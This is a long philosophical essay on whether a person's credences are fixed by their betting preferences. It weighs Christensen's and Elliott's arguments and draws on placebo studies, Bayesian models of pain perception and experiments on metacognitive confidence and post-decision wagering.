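The third premise is that a single state produces all of these effects. People who would bet that there is an intruder in the house also tend to feel afraid and to say that someone is there. If a credence were only a readiness to prefer certain bets, Christensen argues, it would be a mystery why fear tends to accompany it. A single state that causes both the preference and the fear would explain why they occur together.

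Finally, he claims that confidence's links to emotion and reasoning are as basic and obvious as its link to preference, so it would be arbitrary to define confidence by just one of them. The choice of definition could also affect which credences we attribute to someone. If one set of credences fits a woman's preferences perfectly, but another fits her fears and inferences much better, the second might be the best interpretation overall.

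Christensen allows that credences might consist of a large cluster of causes and effects that includes preferences, though he doubts it. He does link credences to preferences through a standard of rationality, which is that an ideally rational person would rather have a prize depend on the more probable of two events. Holmes falls short of this standard even though his preferences are consistent with each other.

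The third premise is easier to resist than it looks, because a credence might be just a disposition to choose, and the brain state underlying it might also cause fear. Similarly, copper conducts both heat and electricity well because the same electrons carry both, but we can define electrical conductivity without mentioning heat. Christensen needs "credence" to name the common cause of the choices and the fear, rather than the disposition to choose. Ordinary explanations favour him, because we say that the man is afraid because he is confident there is an intruder, and it would be odd to say that he is afraid because he is disposed to bet on one.

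### Leaving the room because of a cockroach

Emotions can also interfere with how a belief affects choice. Meacham and Weisberg, who build on Christensen's argument, point out that many people know cockroaches are harmless but would sooner leave the room than brush one off their desk.

Suppose Oscar has a credence of 0.001 that touching the cockroach would make him ill. For him, being ill has a utility of −100, leaving the room −1, and brushing the cockroach away without getting ill 0. Brushing it away has an expected utility of 0.001 × (−100) = −0.1, so he should stay. If he leaves, an observer who knew these utilities and assumed that he maximises expected utility would conclude that his credence in getting ill is at least 0.01, which is ten times his actual credence.

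The observer could allow for disgust by giving the mere act of touching a cockroach a utility of −5. But then leaving is Oscar's best option whatever he thinks about the risk, so the observer can't infer anything about his credence from his choice.

Oscar's other choices would be more informative. He would pay almost nothing for a ticket that pays $1 if a colleague who brushes the cockroach away falls ill. So the example shows the risk of relying on one choice, or on a simple theory of choice, but it doesn't refute the determination claim, which covers all of his choice dispositions.

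### Accounts that count many effects

If preference is only one of a credence's many effects, a definition of credence could include the others. According to *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel 2002), to believe something is to match closely enough the pattern of behaviour, experience and thought that people associate with that belief. For example, if Joe believes there is beer in his fridge, he will go there when he wants one and will probably offer one to a thirsty guest. He will also feel surprised if he finds no beer, and he will infer that the fridge isn't empty. No one disposition is necessary or sufficient, and some failures to act as expected don't count against the belief. If Joe offers his guest nothing because he is stingy, he still believes that he has beer.

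Someone who is less confident in a proposition hesitates to assert it, or refuses to if a mistake would be serious. She is less surprised to learn that it is false, and she doesn't follow its consequences as far in her reasoning. If Joe were unsure, he might tell his guest, "let me check to see if we have any beer".

Suppose Ines's credence in rain is 0.7 and Paul's is 0.9. Paul should say flatly that it will rain, while Ines should say only that it probably will. Ines should keep some picnic food in the fridge in case it stays dry, while Paul should make no plans for a dry day. If they wake up to a blue sky, Paul should be astonished and Ines only mildly surprised.

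These differences show who is more confident, but they don't give us the numbers 0.7 and 0.9. We could try to get a number by comparing Ines's surprise at a dry day with her surprise when someone draws a blue ball from a bag of seven red balls and three blue ones. If she is equally surprised by both, her credence in rain may be 0.7. But this works only if she believes what we tell her about the bag, and if her surprise about the weather isn't mixed with delight at getting her picnic.

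Schwitzgebel bases his list on common sense. Psychofunctionalists, who hold one form of functionalism, instead leave scientists to discover which causes and effects make a state a belief. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, defend such a theory as an alternative to Schwitzgebel's. In their view, a belief is a relation to a structured mental representation, and the relation counts as belief because of the generalisations about how people acquire, store and change their beliefs. If we extend this approach to credences, psychologists might discover that surprise matters little to whether a state is a credence and resistance to contrary evidence matters a lot.

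For example, take the barometer that has an 80% chance of falling if rain is on the way and a 20% chance if it isn't. Suppose Ines and Paul both trust it, and it doesn't fall. If they revise their credences by the rules of probability, their new credences in rain are:

Ines: (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.14/0.38, or about 0.37

Paul: (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69

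Ines now expects a dry day, while Paul still expects rain. But a psychofunctionalist wouldn't assume that people follow these rules, and would need experiments to show how people at each level of confidence actually change their minds. Without those results, the psychofunctionalist can't say exactly what distinguishes a credence of 0.7 from one of 0.9.

All of these accounts can treat betting as evidence, but they disagree when the evidence conflicts. Suppose Ines bets as if her credence were 0.7, but her surprise and her reasoning are like Paul's. If a credence is just a disposition to choose, hers is 0.7. A psychofunctionalist would look for the state that the laws of psychology describe, and try to find out what is distorting either her bets or her other reactions. Schwitzgebel would only describe her mixed dispositions. He writes that once we know all of a person's dispositions, "the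 case is closed", and it is a mistake to ask what she *really* believes.

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel describes Kaipeng, a convert to Stoicism who sincerely judges that death is not bad but trembles on the battlefield, and not only because he expects pain. The philosopher Tamar Gendler would say that Kaipeng believes death is not bad but has a conflicting "alief", her word for the state behind automatic and habitual reactions. Schwitzgebel thinks it is inaccurate to say either that Kaipeng has the belief or that he lacks it. Giving him a middling credence wouldn't help, because his confidence in argument and terror in battle are unlike the mild uncertainty someone has about the toss of a die.

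Both readings pose a problem for Christensen's third premise. If Gendler is right, some fears don't come from the state that guides a person's considered judgements, and if Schwitzgebel is right, a person's reactions sometimes don't fit any single credence. But most people who feel sure there is an intruder are also afraid and ready to call the police, and a common cause is still a good explanation for that.

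### Elliott's reply

Elliott agrees with Christensen that an account of credence shouldn't mention only preferences. But he separates the question of what it takes to have a certain credence from the question of why it makes sense to measure credences with numbers. Other effects of credences may help answer the first question. He thinks preference has a unique role in answering the second, and therefore deserves extra weight in answering the first.

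Elliott illustrates the weighting with a toy model. Suppose a credence has three typical roles, A, B and C, worth 3, 2 and 1 points. A state counts as that credence if it scores at least 4 points and no other state scores higher. A state with roles A and C scores 4 and qualifies. A state with only B and C scores 3, as does a state with only A, so neither qualifies. Role A is therefore necessary but not sufficient, and we can't say what the credence is without mentioning B and C. Elliott thinks the link to preference is like role A.

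This follows from the points he chose. If each role were worth 2 points, any two would be enough, so he needs a reason to give preference more. He says he could accept that a state was a credence even if it had no interesting connection to the placebo effect, but not if it had no suitable connection to preference. He also imagines a child who has overwhelming evidence that there is no werewolf in the closet but acts as though there is one. We would say that the child is confident there is a werewolf, because that explains the child's behavior, even though it fits the evidence badly.

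But Oscar, like the child, acts as though he is in danger, and we don't conclude that he thinks the cockroach is dangerous. Perhaps we treat the two differently because we imagine the child insisting that the werewolf is real and begging someone to check, while Oscar admits that his reaction is silly. The child's case supports giving preference more weight than evidence, but it doesn't show that preference outweighs everything else a person says, thinks and feels.

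Elliott's second reason is that preferences explain why credences can be measured numerically, since each person values a bet at a certain fraction of its prize. Fear has no obvious equivalent, since someone whose credence that there is an intruder doubles need not become twice as afraid. Elliott thinks no other effect of credence comes as close to explaining why we can measure it numerically, even in people who aren't ideally rational.

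Elliott doesn't claim to have refuted the rival view that comparisons of confidence explain the numbers. So his reply shows that one can accept all of Christensen's examples and still give preference a special place, but not that preference must have that place.

### What an extra effect proves

An effect of credences on something besides choice refutes the constitutive claim only if that effect, or the state that produces it, is part of what having a credence *is*. The ability to conduct heat isn't part of electrical conductivity, even though the two go together.

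In *I Hear You Feel Confident*, Bricker (2022) argues that credence has an emotional component. People's voices tend to fall in pitch when they say something confidently and rise when they are unsure. In experiments by Xiaoming Jiang and Marc Pell, listeners could quickly judge a speaker's confidence from such cues. Other studies found that people can partly do this even when the speech is nonsense, and that patients who have trouble hearing emotion in a voice often have trouble hearing confidence too. Bricker tentatively concludes that we detect confidence the way we detect emotions because it is partly an emotion.

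This is some evidence, but how we detect a state needn't show what the state is. A doctor can detect an infection from a fever, though the fever isn't part of the infection. Bricker recognises this problem and tries to solve it with evidence from introspection and everyday speech, such as people saying they *feel* confident. Someone who accepts the constitutive claim could reply that the feeling usually accompanies a credence without being part of it.

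To refute the determination claim, a critic needs two people who share all their choice dispositions but differ in some other way *because* their credences differ. Ines and Paul are not such a pair, because although they differ in how much a dry day surprises them, they also bet differently. If two housemates hear a noise and would make all the same choices, but only one of them is terrified, the difference may not come from their credences, since the terrified one might just be more timid.

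Some emotions may be no more use than choices for finding such a pair. Vera and Walt have the same preferences under Jeffrey's decision theory, though Vera is 0.5 confident of winning her bet and Walt is 0.75 confident. Suppose the strength of a hope or fear is the credence in an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be:

Vera's hope of winning: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5; her fear of losing: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

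Walt's hope of winning: 0.75 × 1 = 0.75; his fear of losing: 0.25 × 3 = 0.75

Vera and Walt each hope exactly as much as they fear. Walt's feelings are one and a half times as strong on this scale, but we have no independent way to match the units of his utility to hers. Surprise is a more promising way to tell their credences apart, if it depends only on credence. Losing should then surprise Walt more than Vera, because he thought it only half as likely as she did.

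The broadest version of the determination claim also covers what people would choose if they had different desires. Christensen replies that there could be a creature that represents the world in degrees but has no preferences. Its nature might make it unable to acquire any, or able to acquire them only in circumstances that would destroy its beliefs. There may then be no facts about what such a creature would choose if its desires changed and its credences stayed the same.

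Galen Strawson's "weather watchers", which Schwitzgebel discusses, raise a similar problem. They have beliefs and desires about the weather but are by nature unable to act on them. One could be confident of rain and another doubtful, yet neither would choose anything, whatever it wanted. Schwitzgebel can distinguish them by their thoughts and feelings. Elliott could distinguish them by their preferences, but only if a preference is a mental attitude and not a disposition to choose. So if weather watchers are possible, choices in the ordinary sense don't determine every possible creature's credences, though this tells us little about people, who can act.

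### An experiment that could separate credence from choice

To look for such a difference in people, researchers would need to change a credence, then measure choices and some other effect separately. They could use a bag of red and blue balls and measure surprise by how much people's pupils widen when they see a blue one.

The researchers first tell one randomly chosen group that seven of the ten balls are red, and another that nine are. In some rounds, participants choose between $8 if the next ball is red and a lottery with stated odds of paying $8, as in Healy and Kagel's experiments. In other rounds, they watch a draw with no money at stake, so that winning and losing can't affect their pupils. The lighting stays the same, and half the participants see the two colours reversed, in case one colour affects the pupils more.

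If the second group values the bet on red more highly and is more surprised by a blue ball, then the measurements work, and surprise probably depends on credence. But this result would be compatible with the determination claim, because the two groups would also have chosen differently.

To test that claim, researchers need groups that make the same choices. Suppose they tell one group that seven of the ten balls are red, and let another group estimate the proportion by watching a hundred draws, seventy of them red. Both groups then value a bet that pays $8 on red as much as a 70% chance of $8, but blue balls surprise the second group more. The second group may be more confident of red in a way that doesn't affect its choices, or people who have watched many red balls may react more strongly to a blue one, however confident they are of red.

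Two more groups could help to decide between these explanations. The third group watches the same hundred draws, but the researchers then replace the bag with one that holds five balls of each colour, and tell the group they have done so. The fourth group hears about the new bag without having watched any draws. If the third group is more surprised by blue than the fourth, even though both bet as if red had a 50% chance, habit is the more likely explanation. If the two groups are equally surprised, habit is less likely and a difference in credence becomes more plausible. The researchers could look for more evidence of that difference by asking participants how likely red is and what they infer from further draws.

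The researchers also have to measure choices precisely. If they can only measure each group's credence to within 10 percentage points, they might miss a 5-point difference between the groups. They should decide in advance the largest difference they will ignore, and recruit enough people to detect anything larger. They should compare individuals as well as averages, because two groups can have the same average even if few of their members choose alike.

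Even then, someone could defend the determination claim by saying that the groups would differ in some untested choice. No experiment can test every choice, but the researchers could ask defenders of the claim beforehand which choices they expect to differ, and include those.

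## Placebo effects as evidence of how strongly someone believes

Patients often feel better after taking a pill that contains no drug if they think it contains one. Christensen counted this among the effects of confidence, and it looks like a good example for him, because people can't simply choose to feel less pain. To use it as evidence about credences, we need to know how much of the improvement comes from the belief, and whether a stronger belief produces a larger improvement.

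### Separating the placebo effect from ordinary recovery

Rutherford, Wall and colleagues (2017), in *Patient Expectancy as a Mediator of Placebo Effects in Antidepressant Clinical Trials*, define placebo effects as the benefits of a substance or procedure that don't come from its inherent powers. A patient can improve, or seem to, after taking a placebo without a placebo effect, because many illnesses get better on their own and hopeful doctors may see improvement where there is none. *A Model of Placebo Response in Antidepressant Clinical Trials* also lists supportive contact with clinic staff as a separate source of change.

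Another cause of apparent improvement is regression to the mean. Suppose a trial admits only people who score at least 16 on a depression scale. Lena's score is usually about 14, but it varies, so she can join only in a bad week. By her next visit she will probably score lower, whatever the doctors give her.

We therefore learn little from comparing patients before and after a placebo. Researchers need groups that would recover equally well on their own but have different beliefs about their treatment. They can create such groups by assigning patients at random, then telling each group something different.

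### Changing the stated chance of a real drug

Pollo, Amanzio and Benedetti (2001), in *Response expectancies in placebo analgesia and their clinical relevance*, studied patients recovering from chest surgery. For three days, every patient had a drip of salt water and could ask for the painkiller buprenorphine at any time. The only difference was how the drip was described to them.

| What patients heard about the drip | Buprenorphine received | Reduction |
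|---|---|---|
| Nothing about pain relief | 11.55 mg | |
| It is either a powerful painkiller or a placebo | 9.15 mg | 2.40 mg (21%) |
| It is a powerful painkiller | 7.65 mg | 3.90 mg (34%) |

All three groups had equally good pain relief. If the patients' credences that the drip contained a painkiller were 0, 0.5 and 1, and the effect rose in proportion, the middle group would have needed 1.95 mg less than the first. The actual reduction was fairly close, at 2.40 mg. But those credences are guesses, because some patients who heard nothing may have assumed that a hospital drip does some good, and "either a painkiller or a placebo" doesn't have to mean even odds.

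Asking for a painkiller is also a choice, so this isn't a clean case of a credence affecting something other than choice. Patients who thought the drip was strong might have asked for less buprenorphine because they saw no need for more. But if that were the whole explanation, they should have been in more pain than the others, and they weren't. More likely, the belief reduced their pain, which made them want buprenorphine less. An observer who assumed that patients' desires stay the same when their credences change would misinterpret these requests.

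Rutherford and colleagues studied 55 adults with depression. All of them first learned that they had a 75% chance of getting citalopram, an antidepressant. The researchers then told a randomly chosen group that they would certainly get it. They told the rest that they might get either citalopram or a placebo, which the researchers treat as a 50% chance of getting citalopram. In fact, about four in five of the second group got citalopram.

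Before taking anything, patients rated their chances of recovery and how they expected to feel by the end of the study. On a scale from 2 to 14, the average rating rose from 11.2 to 12.1 in the group that was certain of getting the drug and from 10.8 to 11.0 in the group that was not. Eight weeks later, patients who knew they were taking citalopram had improved by 6.2 points more on the depression scale than patients who took it without being sure. This difference is large, since antidepressants beat placebos by only about 3 points on average in trials published in 2008.

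In Rutherford and colleagues' estimates, patients' stated expectations account for only about a fifth of the difference between the groups. That result only just reached statistical significance, and a similar estimate based on patients' own reports of their symptoms didn't. The researchers randomized the groups but not the expectancy ratings, so patients who gave high ratings may have differed in other ways that helped them recover.

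The ratings may have changed so little partly because believing you have a drug is different from believing you will recover. Suppose Lena thinks she has a 60% chance of recovering with citalopram and a 40% chance with a placebo. If she has a 50% chance of getting the drug, her credence in recovery should be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. If she is certain of getting it, her credence should be 0.6. So doubling the chance of a real drug raises her credence in recovery, which is probably the one that matters, by only 0.1.

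*Placebo and the law of identification* objects that the researchers didn't ask whether patients expected to feel the same or worse, but the possible answers ran from "much worse" to "much better". The paper also says that symptoms at least halved in 53.8% of the patients who were certain of getting the drug and 25% of the other group. But the 25% is one of the four patients who got a placebo. The figure was 45% among those who took citalopram without being sure of it, and differences of this size could easily be due to chance in such a small study.

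A more serious complication is that the two groups began to differ only in the fourth week. Rutherford and colleagues suggest that hopeful patients may have become more active, taken their pills more reliably or worked better with their doctors. Each involves choices, so belief may have produced some of the benefit through what patients chose to do.

*Functional Neuroimaging Correlates of Placebo Response in Patients*, a review of brain-imaging studies, describes a similar trial with 23 depressed patients. Even before any treatment, patients who had been told they would certainly get citalopram had less activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, when they saw sad faces. The more a patient's expectations had improved, the more this activity had fallen. People don't choose how active their amygdala is, but the result needs repeating because only nine patients were in the group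 certain of getting the drug.

Comparisons between trials also suggest that the stated chance of receiving a drug matters. Rutherford and colleagues cite a 2010 analysis by Sinyor and others of how many patients responded to antidepressants in three kinds of trial. The figure was 65.4% when every patient got one of two drugs, 57.7% when some got a placebo instead, and 51.7% when the trial compared a single drug with a placebo. We would expect this order if more confident patients did better, but the trials may have differed in other ways.

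In other studies, pain relief doesn't rise steadily with the chance of receiving the drug. In *Opioid analgesia alters corticospinal coupling along the descending pain system*, healthy volunteers got as much relief from the opioid remifentanil when they had a 50% chance of receiving it as when they were certain of receiving it. Perhaps a 50% chance had already raised their expectations about as far as they would go.

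*Effects of Expectation on Placebo-Induced Dopamine Release in Parkinson Disease* (Lidstone et al., 2010) describes a brain-imaging study in which researchers told each of 35 patients that they had a 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% chance of getting their usual drug, then gave them all a placebo. Only the patients told 75% released significantly more dopamine. Each group had only about nine patients, so the researchers could have missed smaller effects in the others. But dopamine may also respond to the prospect of an uncertain reward, in which case a patient who is sure of getting the drug could release less than one who thinks it is only likely.

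Dopamine may not be what produces placebo pain relief, either. Kunkel, Asan and colleagues (2024) used drugs to raise or lower dopamine activity and concluded, in the words of their title, that *Dopamine has no direct causal role in the formation of treatment expectations*. Even if a scan could reveal how much dopamine someone released, we would need a rule to convert the amount into a credence, and a response that peaks at 75% would give the same reading for two different credences.

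### Weighing expectation against sensation

Pain researchers have a more exact theory of how confidence could matter. Anchisi and Zanon (2015), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Sensory and Cognitive Integration in Pain Perception*, and others treat the pain a person feels as an estimate that combines what the person expects with the signal from the nerves. Each counts in proportion to its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation, a measure of spread. In words, the formula in *Controllability changes pain perception by increasing the precision of expectations* is:

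felt pain = (precision of expectation × expected pain + precision of signal × signalled pain) / (precision of expectation + precision of signal)

Suppose Lena puts on a cream and expects a pain of 30 on a scale from 0 to 100, while the signal from her nerves is 60. If both have a standard deviation of 10, both have a precision of 0.01, and she feels

(0.01 × 30 + 0.01 × 60) / 0.02 = 45

The placebo effect is 15 points. If she is less sure what to expect, and her expectation has a standard deviation of 20, its precision is only 0.0025. She then feels

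(0.0025 × 30 + 0.01 × 60) / 0.0125 = 54

Now the placebo effect is only 6 points, although her best guess was 30 both times.

Precision describes a whole set of credences, though it isn't one itself. If Lena's expectation follows a bell curve centered on 30, her credence that the pain will be between 20 and 40 is 0.68 when the standard deviation is 10 and 0.38 when it is 20.

Telling patients that they have a 50% chance of getting a painkiller, rather than that they will certainly get it, changes both the average pain they expect and the precision of that expectation. If Lena expects a pain of 30 with the painkiller and 60 without it, her average expectation rises from 30 to 45 and also becomes more spread out. To test the model, researchers have to change the spread without changing the average.

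In *The periaqueductal gray and Bayesian integration in placebo analgesia*, Grahl, Onat and Büchel (2018) studied placebo pain relief in 62 healthy volunteers. They applied painful heat to each volunteer's arm, sometimes with a sham electrical treatment. At first they lowered the heat during the treatment so that it seemed to work. One group got the same lower temperature every time, while for the other it varied around the same average. Then the researchers used equal heat with and without the treatment. Volunteers who had experienced steady relief rated the pain 6.95 points lower with the treatment than without it, compared with 1.16 points lower for the others.

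That comparison leaves out 13 people, because Grahl and colleagues included only those whose earlier ratings had been as steady or as variable as intended. Choosing people by how they reacted undoes some of the benefit of random assignment. When the researchers fitted the model to all 62 people, it fit 31 of them clearly better than a rival model in which the earlier experience made no difference. The rival fit 7 clearly better, and neither model fit the other 24 much better. The researchers also calculated each person's precision from how much their pain ratings varied, which may not match how confident the person felt.

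In *The role of pain expectancy and its confidence in placebo hypoalgesia*, Camerone, Tosi and Romano (2025) told 60 volunteers, split into three groups, that an imposing but inactive device would reduce pain, increase it or do nothing. Before each electric shock, the volunteers rated from 0 to 10 how much pain they expected and how confident they were in that expectation. Compared with the group told to expect no effect, reported pain was about 0.7 points lower in the group told to expect less pain and about 0.6 points higher in the group told to expect more.

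Confidence made a small difference. Each extra point of expected pain went with about 0.2 points more felt pain for someone with no confidence in their prediction, and about 0.5 points more for someone with complete confidence. But Camerone and colleagues found the data about nine times more likely under a simpler model, in which confidence didn't change the influence of expectation. In a second analysis, more confident people felt pain closer to what they had predicted. This is weak support for the theory because every shock had the same strength, so someone who had learned what the shocks were like would predict them well and also feel confident, even if confidence had no effect on pain.

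*Expectation generation and its effect on subsequent pain and visual perception* (Botvinik-Nezer, Geuter and colleagues, 2025) provides less favourable evidence. The researchers showed 45 people ten ratings that supposedly came from earlier participants, then applied heat or showed them a flickering checkerboard. The ten ratings averaged 30 or 70 and were either close together or spread out. People's own ratings of both heat and checkerboards moved towards the average they had seen. According to the Bayesian model, they should have moved further when the ten ratings were close together. They reliably did so for the checkerboards. For pain, the difference was in the predicted direction but could have been due to chance. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of 70 studies, which found that making pain more or less predictable had no overall effect on how much it hurt.

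There is good evidence that people's expectations affect the pain they report, but much weaker evidence that their confidence in those expectations has a further effect.

### Whether the cause is a belief

A placebo could work through conditioning, without any belief. If Lena's headaches have often eased after she took a white pill, any white pill may come to ease them somewhat, just as Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at the sound of a bell. Conditioning could explain the results of Grahl and colleagues, whose volunteers had experienced many rounds of apparent relief. A treatment that always brings the same relief may also condition people better than one that varies.

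Conditioning is a less likely explanation when researchers change only what they tell people. Camerone and colleagues' volunteers had never experienced the treatment before, because the researchers had made it up. Still, someone who hears "painkiller" may have a conditioned response to the word itself, since relief has often followed it. Many placebo effects probably involve both conditioning and conscious expectation.

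Emotion is another possible cause. A patient who hears that she is getting a powerful painkiller may relax, and pain may bother her less as a result. If she relaxed because she became confident of relief, her credence is still a cause of the relief, but an indirect one. If a doctor's kind voice would have calmed her just as much without changing how confident she was, we can't infer anything about her credence from the relief.

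The expectation might also not be a belief. When two lines of equal length look unequal, measuring them changes what we believe but not how they look. Similarly, whatever sets the "expected pain" in the Bayesian model may be unaffected by much of what a person knows. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They showed people ratings that were unrelated to the heat that followed, which an attentive person might have noticed over 144 trials. The ratings' influence weakened but persisted into the final block, and most participants don't seem to have learned to ignore them.

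On the other hand, the participants may have had good reason to keep trusting the ratings. If high ratings make heat feel more painful, the pain people feel after seeing high ratings will seem to confirm them. Given this misleading evidence, a person could sensibly go on believing that the ratings were informative.

People may also report less pain without feeling less. Someone unsure whether a shock was a 4 or a 5 might say 4 because that is what they predicted. In the study by Camerone and colleagues, the suggestions changed what people reported but not how much the shocks made their skin sweat. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues found that the pattern of brain activity that tracks the strength of a painful stimulus didn't respond to the ratings, but a pattern linked to higher-level influences on pain did. This is compatible with a change in how much the heat hurt, or only in how people judged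 it. If a pain report only repeats an expectation, we learn no more about the person's beliefs from it than from asking them what they expect.

### Pills that patients know are inert

In *Placebos without Deception*, Kaptchuk and colleagues (2010) gave people with irritable bowel syndrome placebos and told them the pills were inert, like sugar pills. These patients reported more improvement than patients who got no pills. If they believed what they were told, they improved while having a credence near 0 that the pills contained a drug.

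This is a problem for measuring that credence by how much a patient improves. It is less of a problem for the general idea that beliefs cause placebo effects, because the doctors also told patients that placebos had been shown to help with their condition. Lena could be certain her pill contains no drug and still be 0.6 confident that she will feel better after taking it.

The control group in the study by Camerone and colleagues is a useful comparison. These volunteers heard that the device was a sham and that it had no effect on pain, so they had neither belief that might have helped them, and their average pain hardly changed. But the comparison is only suggestive, because brief electric shocks are very different from a chronic illness, and people may feel relief out of habit when they take a pill but not when they use an unfamiliar device.

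A sceptic could reply that the patients didn't really improve. They knew whether they were taking pills, so those who were may have reported improvement to please their doctors, and those who weren't may have felt neglected. Others may have suspected that the pills contained a drug. To find out which belief matters, researchers would need to ask patients separately how likely it is that the pill contains a drug and how likely they are to recover, then change one belief without changing the other.

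### Beliefs that help to make themselves true

If confidence helps people to recover, their credence in recovery changes the very chance it is about. Suppose a patient with a credence of *c* that she will recover has this chance of recovering:

chance = 0.3 + 0.4*c*

The numbers are invented, but they make the consequences easy to see.

| Credence in recovery | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
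| 0.2 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.70 |

Only one credence matches the chance it produces. Setting the two equal gives *c* = 0.3 + 0.4*c*, so 0.6*c* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.5. Any lower credence is too pessimistic, and any higher one is too optimistic.

Suppose Lena starts with a credence of 0.2, learns the formula and sees that her chance is 0.38. If she raises her credence to 0.38, her chance rises to about 0.45. Each time she corrects herself, the gap between her credence and 0.5 shrinks to 0.4 of what it was, so her credence approaches 0.5, where it would match her chance. She would have the best chance of recovering if she were certain she would recover, but her credence would then be inaccurate, because her chance would be only 0.7.

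If a stronger placebo effect made the chance of recovery equal to the patient's credence *c*, every credence would be accurate, so an interpreter could not use accuracy to choose between them. Two patients with the same medical history could be 0.2 and 0.8 confident of recovery, and both would be right. Lewis's principles of charity favour credences that are reasonable for someone with a given history, but here they would give no reason to prefer one number to the other.

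This differs from the interference caused by bets, because here the belief changes the outcome even if nobody offers a bet. A bet can still reveal the credence. If Lena is 0.9 confident of recovering and values every cent equally, she should pay up to 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if she does, assuming the ticket itself doesn't affect her confidence or her health. An observer who knew her chance of recovering was 0.66 might think she liked gambling, when she was actually overconfident.

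In principle, the formula also lets us calculate a credence without looking at any choices. If a large group of patients shared one credence and 58% of them recovered, that credence would be (0.58 − 0.3)/0.4 = 0.7. But we would need many patients, because with only 100, chance alone would typically put the recovery rate off by about 5 percentage points and the credence off by about 0.12. We would also need to know the formula already, and someone could discover it only by first measuring patients' credences in another way.

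### What would count against the three claims

Even if credences cause placebo effects, this counts against the constitutive claim only if causing them is part of what a credence is. Elliott doesn't think it is. Open-label placebos give his view some support, because they suggest that a patient can improve without a high credence that the pill contains a drug.

The determination claim is harder to test with these studies, because none of them compares patients who would make all the same choices. Researchers usually changed what people believed, and a patient who is sure a drip contains a painkiller should be willing to bet more on it than one who thinks it may be a placebo. In the study by Pollo and colleagues, the groups even differed in a choice the researchers recorded.

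None of these studies measured both the placebo response and paid bets on the treatment. A study could do so by following the design of the experiment with red and blue balls, but measuring pain instead of surprise. Patients would choose between a bet that pays $8 if their drip contains a painkiller and a lottery with a stated chance of paying $8. The researchers would then compare the pain of patients who made the same choices after being told different things about the drip. They should also include a group that doesn't bet, because patients who stand to win money if the drug is real have another reason to hope that it is.

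A difference in pain might still come from conditioning or a calmer mood. But the researchers could ask these patients how likely the drip is to contain a painkiller, and how likely it is to help. If their answers differed in the same way as their pain, it would be more plausible that the difference in pain came from a difference in credence that didn't show up in their bets.

An observer who has already seen a patient's bets probably couldn't, at present, guess the patient's credence much better by also looking at the placebo response. Pain varies for many reasons, and nobody has a reliable rule for converting an amount of relief into a degree of belief.

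## Confidence in one's own performance, in reports and in wagers

When Ines answers a quiz question, she has some credence that her answer is right. Over the evening she also forms a view of how good she is at quizzes, which may affect how proud she feels and whether she enters again. Psychologists have measured confidence in single answers both by asking people how sure they are and by letting them bet, so we can compare reports with choices as measures of the same credence.

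### From single answers to a view of one's ability

Suppose Ines answers five questions with confidence 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. She should expect to get 3.5 right, the sum of these credences. Before she learns the results, her estimate of her score should therefore be 70%, the average of her confidence in each answer. *The future of metacognition research* describes a student whose confidence in one exam answer affects how well she thinks she did on the whole exam, which in turn affects how academically able she thinks she is. Her opinion of her ability may also affect her confidence in the next answer.

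Rouault, Dayan and Fleming (2019), in *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence*, tested whether people judge their overall ability from their confidence in individual answers. In their first experiment, 29 people judged which of two boxes contained more dots. Each block of 24 judgements mixed two tasks, marked by different colours. A task could be easy or hard, and people got feedback on it either after every answer or not at all. At the end of the block, they chose the task they thought they had done better on, knowing that their bonus would depend on their performance at the chosen task. They also rated their ability at each task.

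People got 85% of the easy judgements right and 67% of the hard ones, with or without feedback. But they thought they had done worse when they had no feedback. Given a choice between an easy task without feedback and a hard one with feedback, they chose the hard one 28 percentage points more often, even though they had done better on the easy one.

Choosing a task was a kind of bet. People without feedback might have had just as high an opinion of their performance but been less willing to stake a bonus on it, because they were less sure of that opinion. Rouault and colleagues think this is unlikely, because people's ratings of their ability were also lower without feedback.

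In the third experiment, 46 people rated their confidence in each answer for which they got no feedback. Their average confidence was 0.80 when they were right and 0.72 when they were wrong. At the end, they usually chose the task they had felt more confident about, and their accuracy and speed did not help to predict the choice once the researchers had accounted for confidence. We would expect this if people average their confidence. But the researchers didn't change anyone's confidence directly, so something else, such as how clear the dots looked, might have influenced both the ratings and the final choice.

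How accurate Ines's stated confidence is depends on whether she gives it before or after she answers. According to *Metacognition about the past and future*, people's forecasts of their own success were less well calibrated than the ratings they gave after answering, and less sensitive to how they did on each question. They seemed to base their forecasts on how they had done over a longer period.

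Rouault and colleagues suggest that people who expect to fail at a task may not try, and that a low opinion of their ability at one task could spread to other tasks and lower their self-esteem. Their experiments didn't test either idea. In *Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias*, which covered about 3,400 people, those with more symptoms of anxiety and depression rated their overall performance lower. These ratings were almost uncorrelated with accuracy. But low mood might cause low confidence rather than result from it.

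Unlike effort, which is at least partly chosen, self-esteem is mostly not a choice. If Ines stops entering quizzes because she thinks she is bad at them, her friend might conclude that she doesn't enjoy them. Knowing that she has low self-esteem could help him see the real reason.

### Betting on an answer already given

In 2007, Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey proposed using bets to find out whether people are aware of what they know. A participant makes a judgement, then stakes a small or large amount on being right. She wins that amount if she is right and loses it if she is wrong. The method assumes, as Persaud (2009) states in *Post-decision wagering*, that someone who is aware that her decision is correct will place a high wager. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, in *Betting on Consciousness*, welcomed the idea because asking people to examine their own awareness may disturb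 it.

Persaud and his colleagues found that people often bet the smaller of two amounts on correct answers, and concluded that they hadn't known those answers were right. One participant had blindsight, a condition in which people with brain damage can respond correctly to things they say they can't see.

Another explanation is that they were afraid of losing. Anyone more than 50% sure of an answer will win more on average with the larger stake. But most people dislike losing a sum more than they like winning it, which psychologists call loss aversion. In 2008, Schurger and Sher objected that loss aversion could change people's wagers without changing their confidence.

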